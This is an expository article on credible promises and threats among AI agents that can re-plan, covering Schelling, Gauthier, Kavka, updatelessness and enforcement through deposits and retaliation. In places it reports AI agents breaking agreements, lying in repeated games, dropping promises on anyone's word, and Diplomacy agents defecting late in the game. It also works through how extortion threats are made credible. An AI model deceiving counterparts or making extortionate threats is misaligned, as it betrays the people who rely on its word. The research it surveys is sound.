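# Credible commitments and threats among AI agents that can re-plan

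## What a commitment is and why re-planning can undo it

A commitment is a statement or act by which an agent fixes, or claims to fix, what it will do later. Economists and game theorists study commitments because many dealings require one side to act first and trust the other to follow through. For example, a customer pays before the goods arrive, and a lender hands over money that the borrower may not return. AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a person or company, face the same problem when they bargain with one another. An agent that makes a promise on Monday normally chooses again on Tuesday. By then the agent may already have got what it wanted from the promise, so it may have less reason to keep it.

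The counterpart is the agent to which a commitment is made. An assurance is a commitment to do something the counterpart wants, such as delivering after payment. A threat is a commitment that, unless the counterpart complies, the agent will do something the counterpart does not want. Re-planning means choosing again what to do, from the present situation, after making a commitment. Reversion occurs when an agent re-plans and abandons its commitment for whatever action now serves it best. Breach is broader and covers any violation, whatever the reason. A supplier that cannot deliver because its warehouse burned down is in breach but has not reverted.

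*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, uses "commitment" more narrowly, for cases where backing out would be impossible or would leave the agent worse off. The wider sense suits AI agents better, because people disagree about which of an agent's announcements bind it. The survey also counts a commitment as credible when others believe it. This is a weak test, because a gullible buyer can believe a swindler. A stricter usage calls a commitment credible only when the counterpart has good reason to expect the agent to carry it out.

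Cheap talk is communication that binds nobody and doesn't itself lower the sender's payoff. It can be useful between agents that want the same thing, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda for the field, notes that it generally works better the more closely the agents' preferences align. It becomes unreliable when an agent gains by announcing one thing and doing another.

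### A prepaid supplier and a costly threat

Suppose a buyer's agent can pay 10 in advance for goods that are worth 15 to it and cost the supplier's agent 6 to deliver. If the deal goes through, the buyer gains 5 and the supplier gains 4. If the supplier takes the money and ships nothing, the supplier gains 10 and the buyer loses 10. Without a deal, both get 0.

Once the money has arrived, the supplier gets 4 if it delivers and 10 if it keeps everything, so an agent that simply does what is best from now on keeps the money. The buyer can work this out beforehand, and it does not pay, because paying would lose it 10 and not paying would lose it nothing. Even if the supplier has promised to deliver, the promise changes none of these payoffs, so both agents miss a trade that they wanted.

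In the second example, an agent demands 4 from a target and threatens to sue if the target refuses. The lawsuit would cost the target 10 and the agent 3. If the target refuses, the agent would lose 3 by suing and nothing by dropping the matter, so it drops the matter. A target that foresees this refuses, because refusing costs it nothing and paying costs it 4.

With these numbers, the buyer should pay if it thinks the chance of delivery is above two thirds, and the target should give in if it thinks the chance of a lawsuit is above 40 per cent. Re-planning pushes both chances toward zero.

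Game theorists call this reasoning from the last move to the first backward induction. UEN Pressbooks' *Some Classic Games of Iterated Dominance* calls an equilibrium "subgame perfect" if it can be found this way. A subgame is the rest of a game from some point onward, and a set of plans is subgame perfect when each agent's plan is a best reply in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. Reinhard Selten introduced the concept in 1965, according to Wikipedia's *Game theory*.

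The clause about subgames that play never reaches is important for threats, as the pair of plans "sue if refused" and "pay" shows. The target does best to pay if it expects the other agent to sue, and that agent loses nothing by planning to sue if the target pays, because it never has to carry out the plan. Neither agent gains by changing its plan alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium, the standard notion of a stable outcome. It is not subgame perfect, because suing is a mistake in the subgame that follows a refusal. The supplier's promise, with the plans "pay" and "deliver", is not even a Nash equilibrium, since a supplier who expects payment gains by switching to "keep the money".

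An agent whose promise works must then do something it would rather not do, while an agent whose threat works never has to carry it out. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, observed that the more certain the punishment is, the less likely the threatener is to have to inflict it. He also distinguished threats from warnings, which only describe what the speaker would do anyway. A firm that says it will match a competitor's price cut may only be giving a warning, in which case re-planning gives it no reason to act differently.

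### Giving up options

Schelling's answer was that a bargainer can gain by having fewer choices. In his words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He recalled much later, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of the founding book of game theory, which he had not read.

His main illustration is a house worth $20,000 to a buyer. The seller knows this and can hold out for nearly that much. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable and irrevocable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so he no longer has to bluff when he refuses to pay it. Once he shows the seller the bet, the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house.

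The bet is a commitment device, meaning anything that removes an agent's later options or changes their payoffs so that the agent keeps a commitment. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* separates "soft" devices, which alter incentives as the bet does, from "hard" ones, which take options away. The usual example of a hard device is an army that cuts off its own retreat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* retells the story of Cortez doing this in Mexico by burning his ships. Soft devices would make both the honest trader's promise and the extortionist's threat in the earlier examples credible. A fine above 6 for non-delivery makes the supplier deliver, and a deposit above 3, forfeited if the threatening agent fails to sue, makes suing its best choice after a refusal.

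Schelling acknowledged that these devices are unreliable. The seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, warning that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. Once everyone with a stake joins the negotiation, the bargaining returns to where it was before the bet. Threats have a similar weakness. After the target has refused, both sides would like the threat undone, so any loophole the target can see in advance makes the threat less believable. Schelling advised leaving as little room as possible for judgement when the time comes to act, which is awkward for an agent that decides what to do by re-planning at that point.

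Promises and threats differ in who can release the agent from them. A buyer can harmlessly release a supplier from a promise to deliver. A threat would be useless if its target could release the threatener, so the threatener has to bind itself to someone else or stake its reputation. For promises, Schelling pointed to the law. A company can borrow money and sign contracts because it has the "right" to be sued, even though that right sounds like a burden.

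He also suggested splitting a large exchange into small ones, so that neither side ever risks more than one instalment. This does not remove the incentive to cheat. If both sides know which instalment is the last, each has a reason to cheat on it, and by backward induction on every earlier one too. The method works when future dealings are worth more than the gain from cheating now.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken

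Two small games illustrate most of the problem. Each cell lists the payoff to the agent choosing the row, then the payoff to the agent choosing the column. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents choose at the same time.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives an agent a higher payoff whatever the other agent does (5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if it defects), so two agents that each choose their best action get 1 each when they could have had 3. Promising to cooperate unconditionally does not help, because the other agent then does best by defecting and getting 5. A conditional commitment, whose content depends on what the other side commits to or does, can help. If one agent can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other cooperates, the other gets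 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates.

Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, trace this idea from Schelling through Nigel Howard's 1971 work to computer programs that condition on one another. They also point out that if both agents say "I will if you will, and I won't if you won't", mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit what they said, so some further rule has to settle which one happens.

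Repetition is the other familiar remedy, but it can fail in the last round. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, considers a Prisoner's Dilemma played twice. With the payoffs above, one agent might say: "Cooperate in the first round and I will cooperate in the second; otherwise I will defect." If the other agent believed this, it would do better to cooperate in round one. Defecting would gain it 2 in that round but lose it 4 in the next, where it would get 1 from mutual defection instead of 5 from defecting against a cooperator. But no rounds follow the second, so the agent that made the promise will defect then, and the promise is not credible. Myerson shows that the promise can hold if the last round is a different game with both a good and a bad stable outcome, because the players can then reward cooperation with the good outcome and punish defection with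 the bad one.

Cooperation can also sustain itself when there is no fixed last round. With the payoffs in the table above, the threat to defect forever after a single defection is enough if each agent values the next round's payoff at least half as much as the present one's. The threat does not deter an agent that cares little about future rounds or does not expect to take part in them.

In Chicken two drivers head straight for each other.

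| Chicken | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Go straight** | 5, 1 | -10, -10 |

In Chicken, going straight is the better choice only if the chance that the other driver also goes straight is below 2 in 13, or about 15 per cent. A driver who convinces the other that he is likely enough to go straight therefore gets the payoff of 5. Schelling's driver does this by speeding up until he can no longer stop. In the version in Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, the driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car. Against such an opponent, an agent that can still re-plan compares 1 with -10 and swerves, whatever it announced earlier. Schelling described commitment as leaving the other side with the last clear chance to avoid disaster, and an agent that always re-plans always keeps that chance for itself. This is a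 losing position in Chicken, but it is much better than the crash that follows when both drivers throw out the wheel. That crash is the outcome feared in what some researchers call a commitment race.

### What is different about AI agents

A language-model agent chooses its next action based on the text in its context, and it chooses again after every message and tool result. A promise it made earlier is part of that text and may affect the next choice a lot or very little. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) reports repeated games in which some models treated announcements as binding while others treated them as cheap talk.

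Often an agent will not be running when its promise falls due. *Empty Commitments* (2026) defines an agent's turn as everything it does between a user's message and handing back control. If an agent promises to review a file once the user sends it, the file's arrival will start a new turn. But an agent that tells a customer "A colleague will call you back" has promised something it cannot deliver if it has no way to pass on the request. Backward induction does not explain this kind of breach, because the agent is not tempted to break its promise.

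An agent's commitment can also be undone by its operator, the person or company that deploys it and can usually rewrite its instructions, replace its model or shut it down. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* argues that agents may by default earn little trust because their deployers can create and destroy them so easily. A supplier's agent might sincerely intend to deliver, but its operator could replace it with one that does not. Outsiders may not need the operator's access to undo a commitment. In the simulated workplace of *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), larger models and those that reason at length before answering dropped promises on anyone's direct word. Yet Schelling listed a bargaining agent with unchangeable instructions among the best commitment devices, provided the other side can see that nobody can change them. Software could fill that role better than any human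 if its operator could prove that it had given up the power to interfere.

Copying can also make an agent's commitments either more or less credible. Leskelä suggests that copies of an agent, or agents that share components, may be able to understand each other well enough to trust each other, and could vouch for one another to strangers. But an agent that can reappear under a new name has little reputation to lose, which is one reason *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* proposes unique identifiers for agents. An AI system can also keep a promise to erase confidential information more easily than a person can, because software can delete a secret and people cannot forget on request.

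The most distinctive feature of AI agents is that an operator can show an agent's code to others, who can then run it and see what it does. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses a case much like that of the prepaid supplier. Alice has $100,000 and considers letting a company's AI manage it. If the AI cooperates, she and the company gain $25,000 each. If it defects, it takes her savings and the profit, $150,000 in all. Without further information, she declines.

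If Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI first, she may still walk away as before, but a better outcome also becomes possible. In that outcome, she simulates the AI five times out of six and otherwise trusts it blindly, while the company instructs its AI to defect only 7 per cent of the time. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. The AI still defects sometimes because, if it never did, Alice would stop paying to simulate it.

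The result assumes that the AI cannot tell a simulation from the real thing, or cannot act on the difference, which is a strong assumption for a capable model. Kovařík and colleagues also describe games in which simulation leaves both players worse off, for instance where cooperation depends on the simulated player's ability to keep something private. Leskelä is also doubtful, because systems trained with present methods may stay about as opaque to one another as human brains are, and possibly more so, since they need not share a common origin as humans do.

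Leskelä adds a reason why assurances may be easier to make credible than threats. Checking what a complicated agent will do takes effort from both sides. A buyer has reason to help a supplier prove its honesty, but the target of a threat has no reason to help prove that the threat is real. Crude automatic devices are an exception because anyone can understand them, and they are better suited to destruction than to trade. If that is right, opaque AI agents might be able to make workable promises but only fairly weak threats, at least until someone builds such devices.

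Researchers disagree about what can bind an agent that is able to re-plan. Some hold that an agent can bind itself through the way it chooses, by keeping to the plan that looked best at the outset even when a fresh calculation favours something else. Others hold that only outside enforcement can bind an agent, by penalizing a breach or making it impossible. Some computer scientists and game theorists argue that programs can commit to one another when each can read the other's code before acting. Other researchers consider the ability to commit dangerous, because agents that have it can make threats they will carry out and lock themselves into conflicts that neither side wanted.

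## The view that an agent can bind itself by keeping to its plan

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) argues that a rational agent can make a credible promise even if it would face no punishment for breaking it. His main example is adapted from David Hume. Two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart, and each does better if they harvest both fields together than if they work alone. The farmer with the earlier crop would receive help first and return it a week later. But he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect, and he is indifferent to his neighbour.

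Suppose this farmer gets 0 if both work alone, 3 if they help each other, and 5 if he accepts help and gives none. Once his own crop is in, returning the help would reduce his payoff from 5 to 3, so the neighbour refuses to help him for the same reason that the buyer would not pay in advance.

Gauthier denies that this is the best a rational farmer can do. A farmer who would return the help gets 3, while one who always chooses the action with the best future outcome gets 0, although both have the same aim and could perform the same actions. Gauthier argues that if good reasoning is supposed to help an agent achieve its aim, the second farmer is reasoning badly.

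The argument assumes that the neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and the farmer a poor liar, so only a sincere assurance will convince the neighbour. The farmer would do best by giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it. But he cannot choose that as a plan, because an assurance he plans to break is not sincere. His best available plan is to give the assurance and honour it.

*Shall We Be Resolute?* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2009) describes the promised benefit of binding oneself this way as mutual advantage without the cost of enforcement systems. Gauthier accepts that the farmer could instead change his own payoffs, for instance by arranging a penalty for himself, but expects this to cost more than a simple, sincere assurance.

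### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen developed a related idea, resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) and compared it with two other ways of handling plans. A myopic chooser adopts whatever plan looks best now without asking whether it will still want to follow it later. A myopic farmer would promise help in good faith, then re-plan after his own harvest and stay at home. A sophisticated chooser foresees that it would re-plan, so it considers only plans that it will want to carry out at every step, which is backward induction applied to oneself. In the harvest case, it ends up working alone. A resolute chooser adopts the plan of mutual help and later carries it out because it has adopted that plan.

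McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, objects that under standard theory people can treat a rule only as a "maxim" for choice, and so must settle for second best. A resolute agent instead treats the rule as a real constraint.

It remains to explain why the agent should comply later, when its preferences have turned against the plan. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen treats the earlier self as partly in control of the later one, and holds that the later self has an incentive to comply where resoluteness gives the best joint result for the two. That is plausible for someone who keeps to a savings plan and benefits in old age, but less plausible for the farmer, whose later self already has the help and would gain 2 by staying at home.

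Gauthier allows a resolute agent to reconsider its plan if the situation differs from what it expected or if its values have changed. The agent may not drop the plan merely because the time has come to carry out an unwelcome part that it foresaw all along. ContractSim, an experiment with language models, uses resolute choice in this sense as a standard of comparison.

### Gauthier's test

An agent that kept every promise would do badly. Gauthier imagines someone who sincerely promises to meet a friend tomorrow, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. Breaking that promise would be rational, so Gauthier needs a way to tell foolish commitments from sound ones.

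Gauthier rejects the rule that an agent should keep only the commitments that were the best available. In his example, a buyer offers $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50. If the buyer felt free to withhold payment whenever he found he had offered too much, nobody who knew this would sell to him. He is also still better off paying $100 for something worth that much to him than if he had made no offer.

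Gauthier compares keeping a commitment with never having made one. When an earlier commitment rules out some of an agent's present options, the agent should honour it if it can expect to do at least as well by honouring it as it would have expected to do without ever making the commitment. Otherwise, it may do whatever is now best.

In the harvest case, the farmer compares the 3 he gets by returning the help with the 0 he would have had without an assurance, so he helps. He does not consider the 5 he could get by breaking his word, and he would still help if that figure were 500.

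Gauthier's example of a threat involves two farmers who maintain a lane together. The one whose farm lies further along it proposes to stop, because he knows that the other needs the lane and will repair it alone. The other threatens to let it fall apart. Suppose that shared maintenance is worth 2 to the threatener, maintaining the lane alone is worth 0, and having no usable lane is worth -2. If his neighbour stops anyway, carrying out the threat gives him -2, whereas if he had made no threat he would be maintaining the lane alone and getting 0. The threat therefore fails the test, and he should go on repairing the lane.

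Gauthier also holds that a rational agent cannot sincerely intend what it expects to have sufficient reason not to do. A farmer who knows he would drop the threat therefore cannot sincerely make it. By this test, the supplier's promise to deliver is credible (4 against 0) and the threat to sue is not (-3 against 0), so an agent that chose this way could trade honestly but not extort.

### Why Gauthier changed his mind about threats

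Gauthier defended threats in 1984. MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, compares Gauthier's theory from that year with his theory from ten years later. On the 1984 theory, it is rational to form an intention if forming it gives the best expected result, and rational to carry out the intention because it was rational to form it.

The main application was nuclear deterrence. Suppose a country values an unanswered attack at -10 and an attack followed by its own retaliation at -20, because retaliation only adds to the deaths. It puts the probability of an attack at 50 per cent without a threat and 10 per cent with a sincere one, so the threat improves its expected result from -5 to -2. *Devils Bargains* (1984), an essay on deterrence, describes the resulting paradox, that it may be right to form the intention to retaliate and wrong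 to fulfil it. Gauthier answered at the time that it would be right to fulfil it too, so the country should retaliate if attacked, even though it would then get -20 instead of -10.

By 1994 he thought that this ignored what the country had learned when it was attacked. It made the threat because it believed that threatening was its best course, and the attack shows that this belief was mistaken, however reasonable it had been. A farmer whose neighbour has just helped him learns no such thing, because his assurance got him the help he wanted. He can therefore honour it knowing that his course of action has served him well, which the country could not know if it retaliated.

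### Exceptions to the contrast between threats and assurances

Gauthier then blurs the contrast by arguing that some assurances fail the test because they carry risk. In his example, an agent offers to return a neighbour's help. The exchange has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 8 to the agent and is otherwise worth 0, while the agent gets 5 without any exchange. The assurance looks worthwhile beforehand because its expected value is 6.4. But if the agent is unlucky, keeping its word leaves it with 0 when it could have had 5, so it should not keep its word.

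The agent could still promise to help only if things turn out well. The neighbour gets 10 if the agent returns the help, 0 if it does not, and 9 without an exchange. Given this conditional promise, the neighbour would expect 8 from the exchange and decline. A supplier whose costs might rise after it has quoted a fixed price would face the same problem.

Carrying out a threat can be rational when the threat is part of a policy. Gauthier gives the example of a firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices. Retaliation may lose money in one case, but the firm asks whether it is better off than if it had never had the policy. If an agent threatens to sue ten targets unless each pays it 4, and eight pay, it collects 32. Suing the two that refuse costs a total of 6, which still leaves the agent 26 better off than if it had never threatened anyone. On Gauthier's view, it is therefore rational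 for the agent to sue.

Gauthier still rules out what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would bring utter disaster on the agent if they failed. No past gains could make up for carrying one out. He also suggests that threat policies may benefit an agent only against people who are less than fully rational, because a rational target may adopt a policy of resisting threats.

These exceptions considerably weaken the result about extortion. Whether an agent may carry out a threat now depends on whether the threat counts as a single act or as one instance of a policy. An AI agent that handles thousands of similar negotiations will usually be following a policy.

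### Updatelessness

Decision theorists who study AI have a more general version of the idea. An updateless agent acts on the policy that looked best before it had any information, even when later information makes another act look better. The standard illustration is a bet called counterfactual mugging. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $100 and gives you nothing in return. If it lands tails, he pays you $1,000, provided he predicts you would have paid him on heads.

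Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth $450 on average if he predicts correctly. After the coin has landed heads, paying loses you $100 and gains you nothing. An ordinary agent would want to bind itself to paying before the toss, and if it can't, it refuses to pay on heads. An updateless agent pays without having bound itself, because it still chooses as if both results were possible.

Under Gauthier's 1994 test, the agent should not pay, because on heads paying leaves it $100 worse off than if it had never adopted the policy. Updatelessness is much closer to his 1984 theory, and it makes no exception for threats. With the numbers for the lane, an updateless farmer who thinks his neighbour is more than 50 per cent likely to give in does best on average by being disposed to carry out the threat. If the neighbour refuses, the farmer carries it out and lets the lane go.

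In Chicken, an updateless driver's choice depends on its starting beliefs about the other driver. Suppose the other driver can see its policy, and will either swerve on learning that it means to go straight or go straight regardless. If the updateless driver's policy is to go straight, it gets 5 against a driver who gives way and -10 against one who doesn't. If its policy is to watch and respond, both kinds of opponent go straight, and it swerves and gets 1. Going straight is the better policy if the chance of facing a driver who gives way is above 11 in 15, or about 73 per cent.

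An updateless driver that starts out at 80 per cent therefore goes straight, even after watching the other driver throw out the steering wheel. One that starts out at 60 per cent swerves. A driver using Gauthier's test on this single encounter would swerve once it saw that the other could not, because a crash is worse than anything it would have faced without a commitment.

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) presents the best-known challenge to unaided commitment, in a thought experiment. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a reliable brain scanner detects the intention, the money will reach your account the next morning, hours before you would have to drink. You are free to change your mind after that. You may not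 hire someone to punish you if you fail to drink, or have a hypnotist implant the intention.

The million dollars gives you a strong reason to intend to drink the toxin, but tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink it. Kavka concludes that you cannot form the intention, or can do so only with great difficulty, because intentions rest on reasons for acting much as beliefs rest on evidence. He had raised the same problem for conditional intentions, such as the intention to retaliate if attacked, in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). If he is right, an agent that expects to re-plan cannot form a sincere intention just because it wants to have one.

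Gauthier replies that you should drink the toxin. A day's illness and a million dollars are better than neither, so drinking passes his test. He points out that almost anyone would agree to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a timer set to pour the toxin into their mouth, if that were the only way to get the money. He concludes that making up your mind to drink must be better, since it spares you the uncomfortable night. His opponents answer that this explains only why you would want to make up your mind, and that drinking is still as pointless as before.

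Kavka allows an exception for anyone too proud to go back on a private vow, who could form the intention by vowing to drink. He treats this as a quirk of character, but nothing in the puzzle rules out an artificial agent with the same trait, and such an agent would collect the million dollars.

### Whether keeping the plan is rational when the time comes

Gauthier's critics grant that an agent can benefit from being disposed to keep its word, but deny that this makes it rational to keep its word when breaking it would be more beneficial. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One repeatedly tries to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to kill them both unless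 he gets a coconut. Gauthier's early theory implies that it is rational for the other man to refuse, even though he will die.

Gauthier's later revision avoids this, because the fatal threat shows that becoming a threat-ignorer was a mistake. Parfit then changes the story so that ignoring threats has already saved the man's life once. The man is better off for having acquired the disposition even if it kills him now, so the revised theory again implies that he should refuse. Parfit also adds a rescue party that has just landed on the beach. Since handing over the coconut would soon set the man free, it is hard to see how refusing could be rational.

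This objection matters less for credibility than it first appears, because a buyer needs to know whether the supplier will deliver, not whether delivering is rational. Parfit agrees that standard self-interest can recommend acquiring a useful disposition, even one that leads to irrational acts. In an example he takes from Schelling, a man threatened by a robber takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats against him become pointless.

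Another of Parfit's objections is more troublesome for an agent that can re-plan. Being trustworthy helps an agent while it is negotiating, but once the other side has done its part, the agent would do better to lose that disposition just long enough to break its promise. An agent that can reconsider how it chooses will notice this. MacIntosh raises a similar difficulty, which he calls the reversion problem, and argues that it defeats both of Gauthier's theories.

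MacIntosh's own solution is for the agent to change what it wants. If the farmer came to care more about keeping his word than about saving effort, helping would be his best choice even if he re-planned. He would, however, have to avoid losing this new preference. The solution looks much like a commitment device, except that it changes the agent's preferences rather than its circumstances.

Bermúdez (2010) attributes the difficulty to a clash of perspectives. Resolute choice seems compelling from a perspective that an agent cannot use to guide its action. Someone looking at the whole harvest can see that the resolute farmer does better, but when the farmer decides whether to help, his own crop is already in the barn and he has nothing left to gain by helping.

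### What the other side has to see

A disposition to keep promises benefits an agent only if the counterpart can detect it. Kavka assumes a perfect detector, whereas Gauthier requires only one accurate enough that deception is not worth the risk. Wapner (2024) adapts the toxin puzzle to imperfect detectors and cites estimates that current lie-detection methods correctly classify both true and false statements about 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

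Suppose that, in the harvest example, the neighbour helps only those he judges trustworthy and judges correctly with probability *p*. A trustworthy farmer then expects 3*p*, and an untrustworthy one who pretends expects 5(1 - *p*), so the trustworthy farmer does better if *p* is above 62.5 per cent. The required accuracy rises with the payoff from breach. If that payoff were 20 instead of 5, the neighbour would have to be right about 87 per cent of the time.

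Updateless agents also depend on others detecting their disposition. In the coin-toss bet, if the predictor is equally likely to err in either direction, paying is the better policy only when the predictor is right more than 55 per cent of the time. Keeping to a plan has no strategic benefit against a counterpart that guesses at random or cannot tell one opaque agent from another. Whether anyone can prove an AI agent's disposition to outsiders is therefore as important to this view as the disposition itself.

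### Information and different starting beliefs

Updatelessness has another drawback, because information is usually worth acting on. Suppose the coin-toss bet depends on whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even. An agent that has not worked out the digit would like to accept the bet. An agent that has worked it out and found that it must pay will refuse if it acts on that knowledge. Yet knowing about mathematics and other agents is useful in many other situations.

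A defender can reply that an updateless agent does not have to avoid new information. It can learn the digit and still act as its earlier self would have wanted, using what it learns wherever its starting beliefs recommend doing so. This is a fair reply, but the agent must still settle in advance which information will affect which actions, when it knows little about the situations it will face.

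In Chicken, a driver might adopt the policy "go straight unless the other driver has thrown out the steering wheel". This avoids the crash, but gives an opponent who knows the policy a strong incentive to throw out the wheel. A driver that ignores what the opponent does cannot be exploited in this way, but it will crash if its starting beliefs were wrong. The driver can only choose between these risks by relying on those beliefs.

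Some researchers propose letting an agent update on the results of its own calculations but not on what it observes. This removes the incentive to commit before thinking, though the agent gives up some bets that a fully updateless agent would win. Another proposal, open-minded updatelessness, lets an agent revise its plan when it becomes aware of possibilities it had overlooked.

Agents that keep perfectly to their plans may also have incompatible plans. Suppose two updateless agents are dividing 100. One decided at the outset to accept no less than 60, because it thought most counterparts would yield, and the other decided to insist on an equal split. Both stick to their policies, so they get nothing. Greater intelligence might help them find a compromise, but it would also help each find new ways to claim a larger share.

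## The view that only outside enforcement binds

Many economists would tell the neighbour in the harvest example to look at the farmer's incentives rather than judge whether the farmer is the kind of person who keeps to a plan. On their view, an agent that can re-plan keeps its word only when it would lose more than it gained by breaking it, so a counterpart should ask what will happen to the agent if it does. The penalty has to come from outside the agent's own way of choosing. A court can impose it, a third party can hold a deposit, or other agents can refuse to deal with a cheat again.

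### How large a penalty must be

Suppose an agent would gain 40 by breaking a promise, and someone would detect the breach 80 per cent of the time. The agent has left a deposit with a third party, which keeps the money if it learns of a breach. On average, breach costs the agent 80 per cent of the deposit, so a deposit of 50 just cancels the gain. In general, the promise holds if

probability of detection × penalty ≥ gain from breach.

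The prepaid supplier, which gains 6 by keeping the buyer's money, would have to deposit 7.5 at the same detection rate. At exactly these amounts, the agent is indifferent between keeping and breaking its commitment, so a cautious counterpart asks for a little more.

In this calculation, the agent keeps the 40 even if caught. If the enforcer takes back the 40, a further penalty of 10 is enough, because the agent still loses 50 in all.

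Enforcers also make mistakes. If this one wrongly punishes an honest agent 5 per cent of the time, breach raises the chance of punishment by only 75 percentage points, and the deposit has to be about 53. An honest agent then loses 2.7 on average even when it keeps its promise, which may deter it from making small deals at all.

A penalty cannot take more from an agent than it has, so an agent with only 30 to deposit cannot credibly promise to pass up a gain above 24 if detection is 80 per cent likely. It can still do a larger deal in instalments, as Schelling suggested, provided someone checks each one before the next begins. The problem is worst with an agent that its operator can create without any assets and delete after a single deal, because a penalty has no effect unless someone with assets is liable for it.

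The same arithmetic applies when a deposit backs a threat. In the lawsuit example, where suing costs the agent 3, the deposit has to be 3.75 if the holder discovers 80 per cent of failures to sue. The target then pays, and the agent gets its deposit back without suing. A system that enforces whatever agents ask it to will therefore help extortionists as well as suppliers.

Unfulfilled threats are harder to detect than broken promises, though. A buyer who does not receive the goods will complain, but the target of a threatened lawsuit has every reason to keep quiet if the agent does not sue, so the holder of the deposit has to find out for itself.

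### Future dealings as a penalty

Agents that expect to meet again can punish each other without a third party. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, an agent can respond to a single defection by defecting in every later round. The discount factor, δ, is the value an agent puts on a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. It can also represent the probability that there will be a next round.

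An agent that keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. An agent that defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

Slow detection raises this threshold. If an agent can defect for two rounds before the other notices, δ must be at least 0.71. Re-planning alone does not undo the threat to retaliate, because defecting is the best reply to an agent that will defect from now on.

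*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) gave an early demonstration of such punishment among AI agents. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe, and nothing in the rules forces them to keep their agreements. Agents that could agree on joint plans beat agents that could not, but those that always kept their agreements did badly against others that agreed to a plan and then deviated from it. Agents that turned against anyone who had broken an agreement with them removed most of the deviators' advantage. Deviators that had learned to play against these punishers kept nearly all their agreements. They tended to break the rest late in the game, when little time remained to punish them.

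### When both sides want to cancel the penalty

The main weakness of enforcement is renegotiation, which means changing or cancelling an agreement by consent of those who made it. Suppose the agent that threatens to sue has deposited 5 with the third party, and the target refuses anyway. The agent will sue, because it loses 3 by suing and would lose the deposit of 5 by not suing. The target will then lose 10. If the third party agreed to return the deposit even without a lawsuit, the agent and the target would save 13 between them. The third party would lose nothing, because it has to return the deposit if the agent sues. The target can therefore offer the third party a small fee to agree, much as the seller in Schelling's example could buy off the holder of the buyer's bet. A target that expects the third party to accept will refuse from the start.

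The third party could even make a deal with the agent alone. If the agent drops the lawsuit and the third party quietly returns 3 of the 5, the agent loses 2 instead of 3 and the third party gains 2.

Promises are less exposed to renegotiation than threats. Once the buyer has paid, delivery costs the supplier 6 and is worth 15 to the buyer, so the supplier would save less by cancelling than the buyer would demand to agree to it. Both would want to cancel only if delivery cost more than 15, and then cancelling is sensible. Carrying out a threat of the kind that needs a deposit hurts both sides, so both can always gain by calling it off. Where renegotiation is easy, enforcement should therefore support honest trade better than extortion.

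Whether a penalty will be enforced also depends on who gets the money. A buyer who stands to receive a supplier's forfeited deposit won't want to cancel the penalty. Permanent retaliation is much easier to cancel, because it also hurts the agent that retaliates. After a defection, both agents get a payoff of 1 per round if they retaliate, but 3 if they forgive each other and cooperate again. If they expect to forgive, neither has a reason to cooperate in the first place.

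One remedy is a penance, in which the defector has to cooperate for one round while the other agent defects, and then both cooperate again. The injured agent gets 5 in that round, so it will not agree to skip the punishment. A penance requires more patience than permanent retaliation. A defector gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, so δ has to be at least 2/3.

Agents can also try to prevent renegotiation by making the penalty automatic, for instance with special hardware or a blockchain. But an enforcer nobody can influence will also impose penalties that everyone has come to regard as a mistake. If people can influence the enforcer, the original problem returns, because the enforcer has also made a promise and can re-plan.

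### Side payments, contracts and mediators

Agents can also change each other's incentives by offering rewards. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, give an example in which one agent can either take 1 for itself or do a favour that gives the other agent 10 and itself nothing. If the other agent binds itself to pay 5 for the favour, each ends up with 5.

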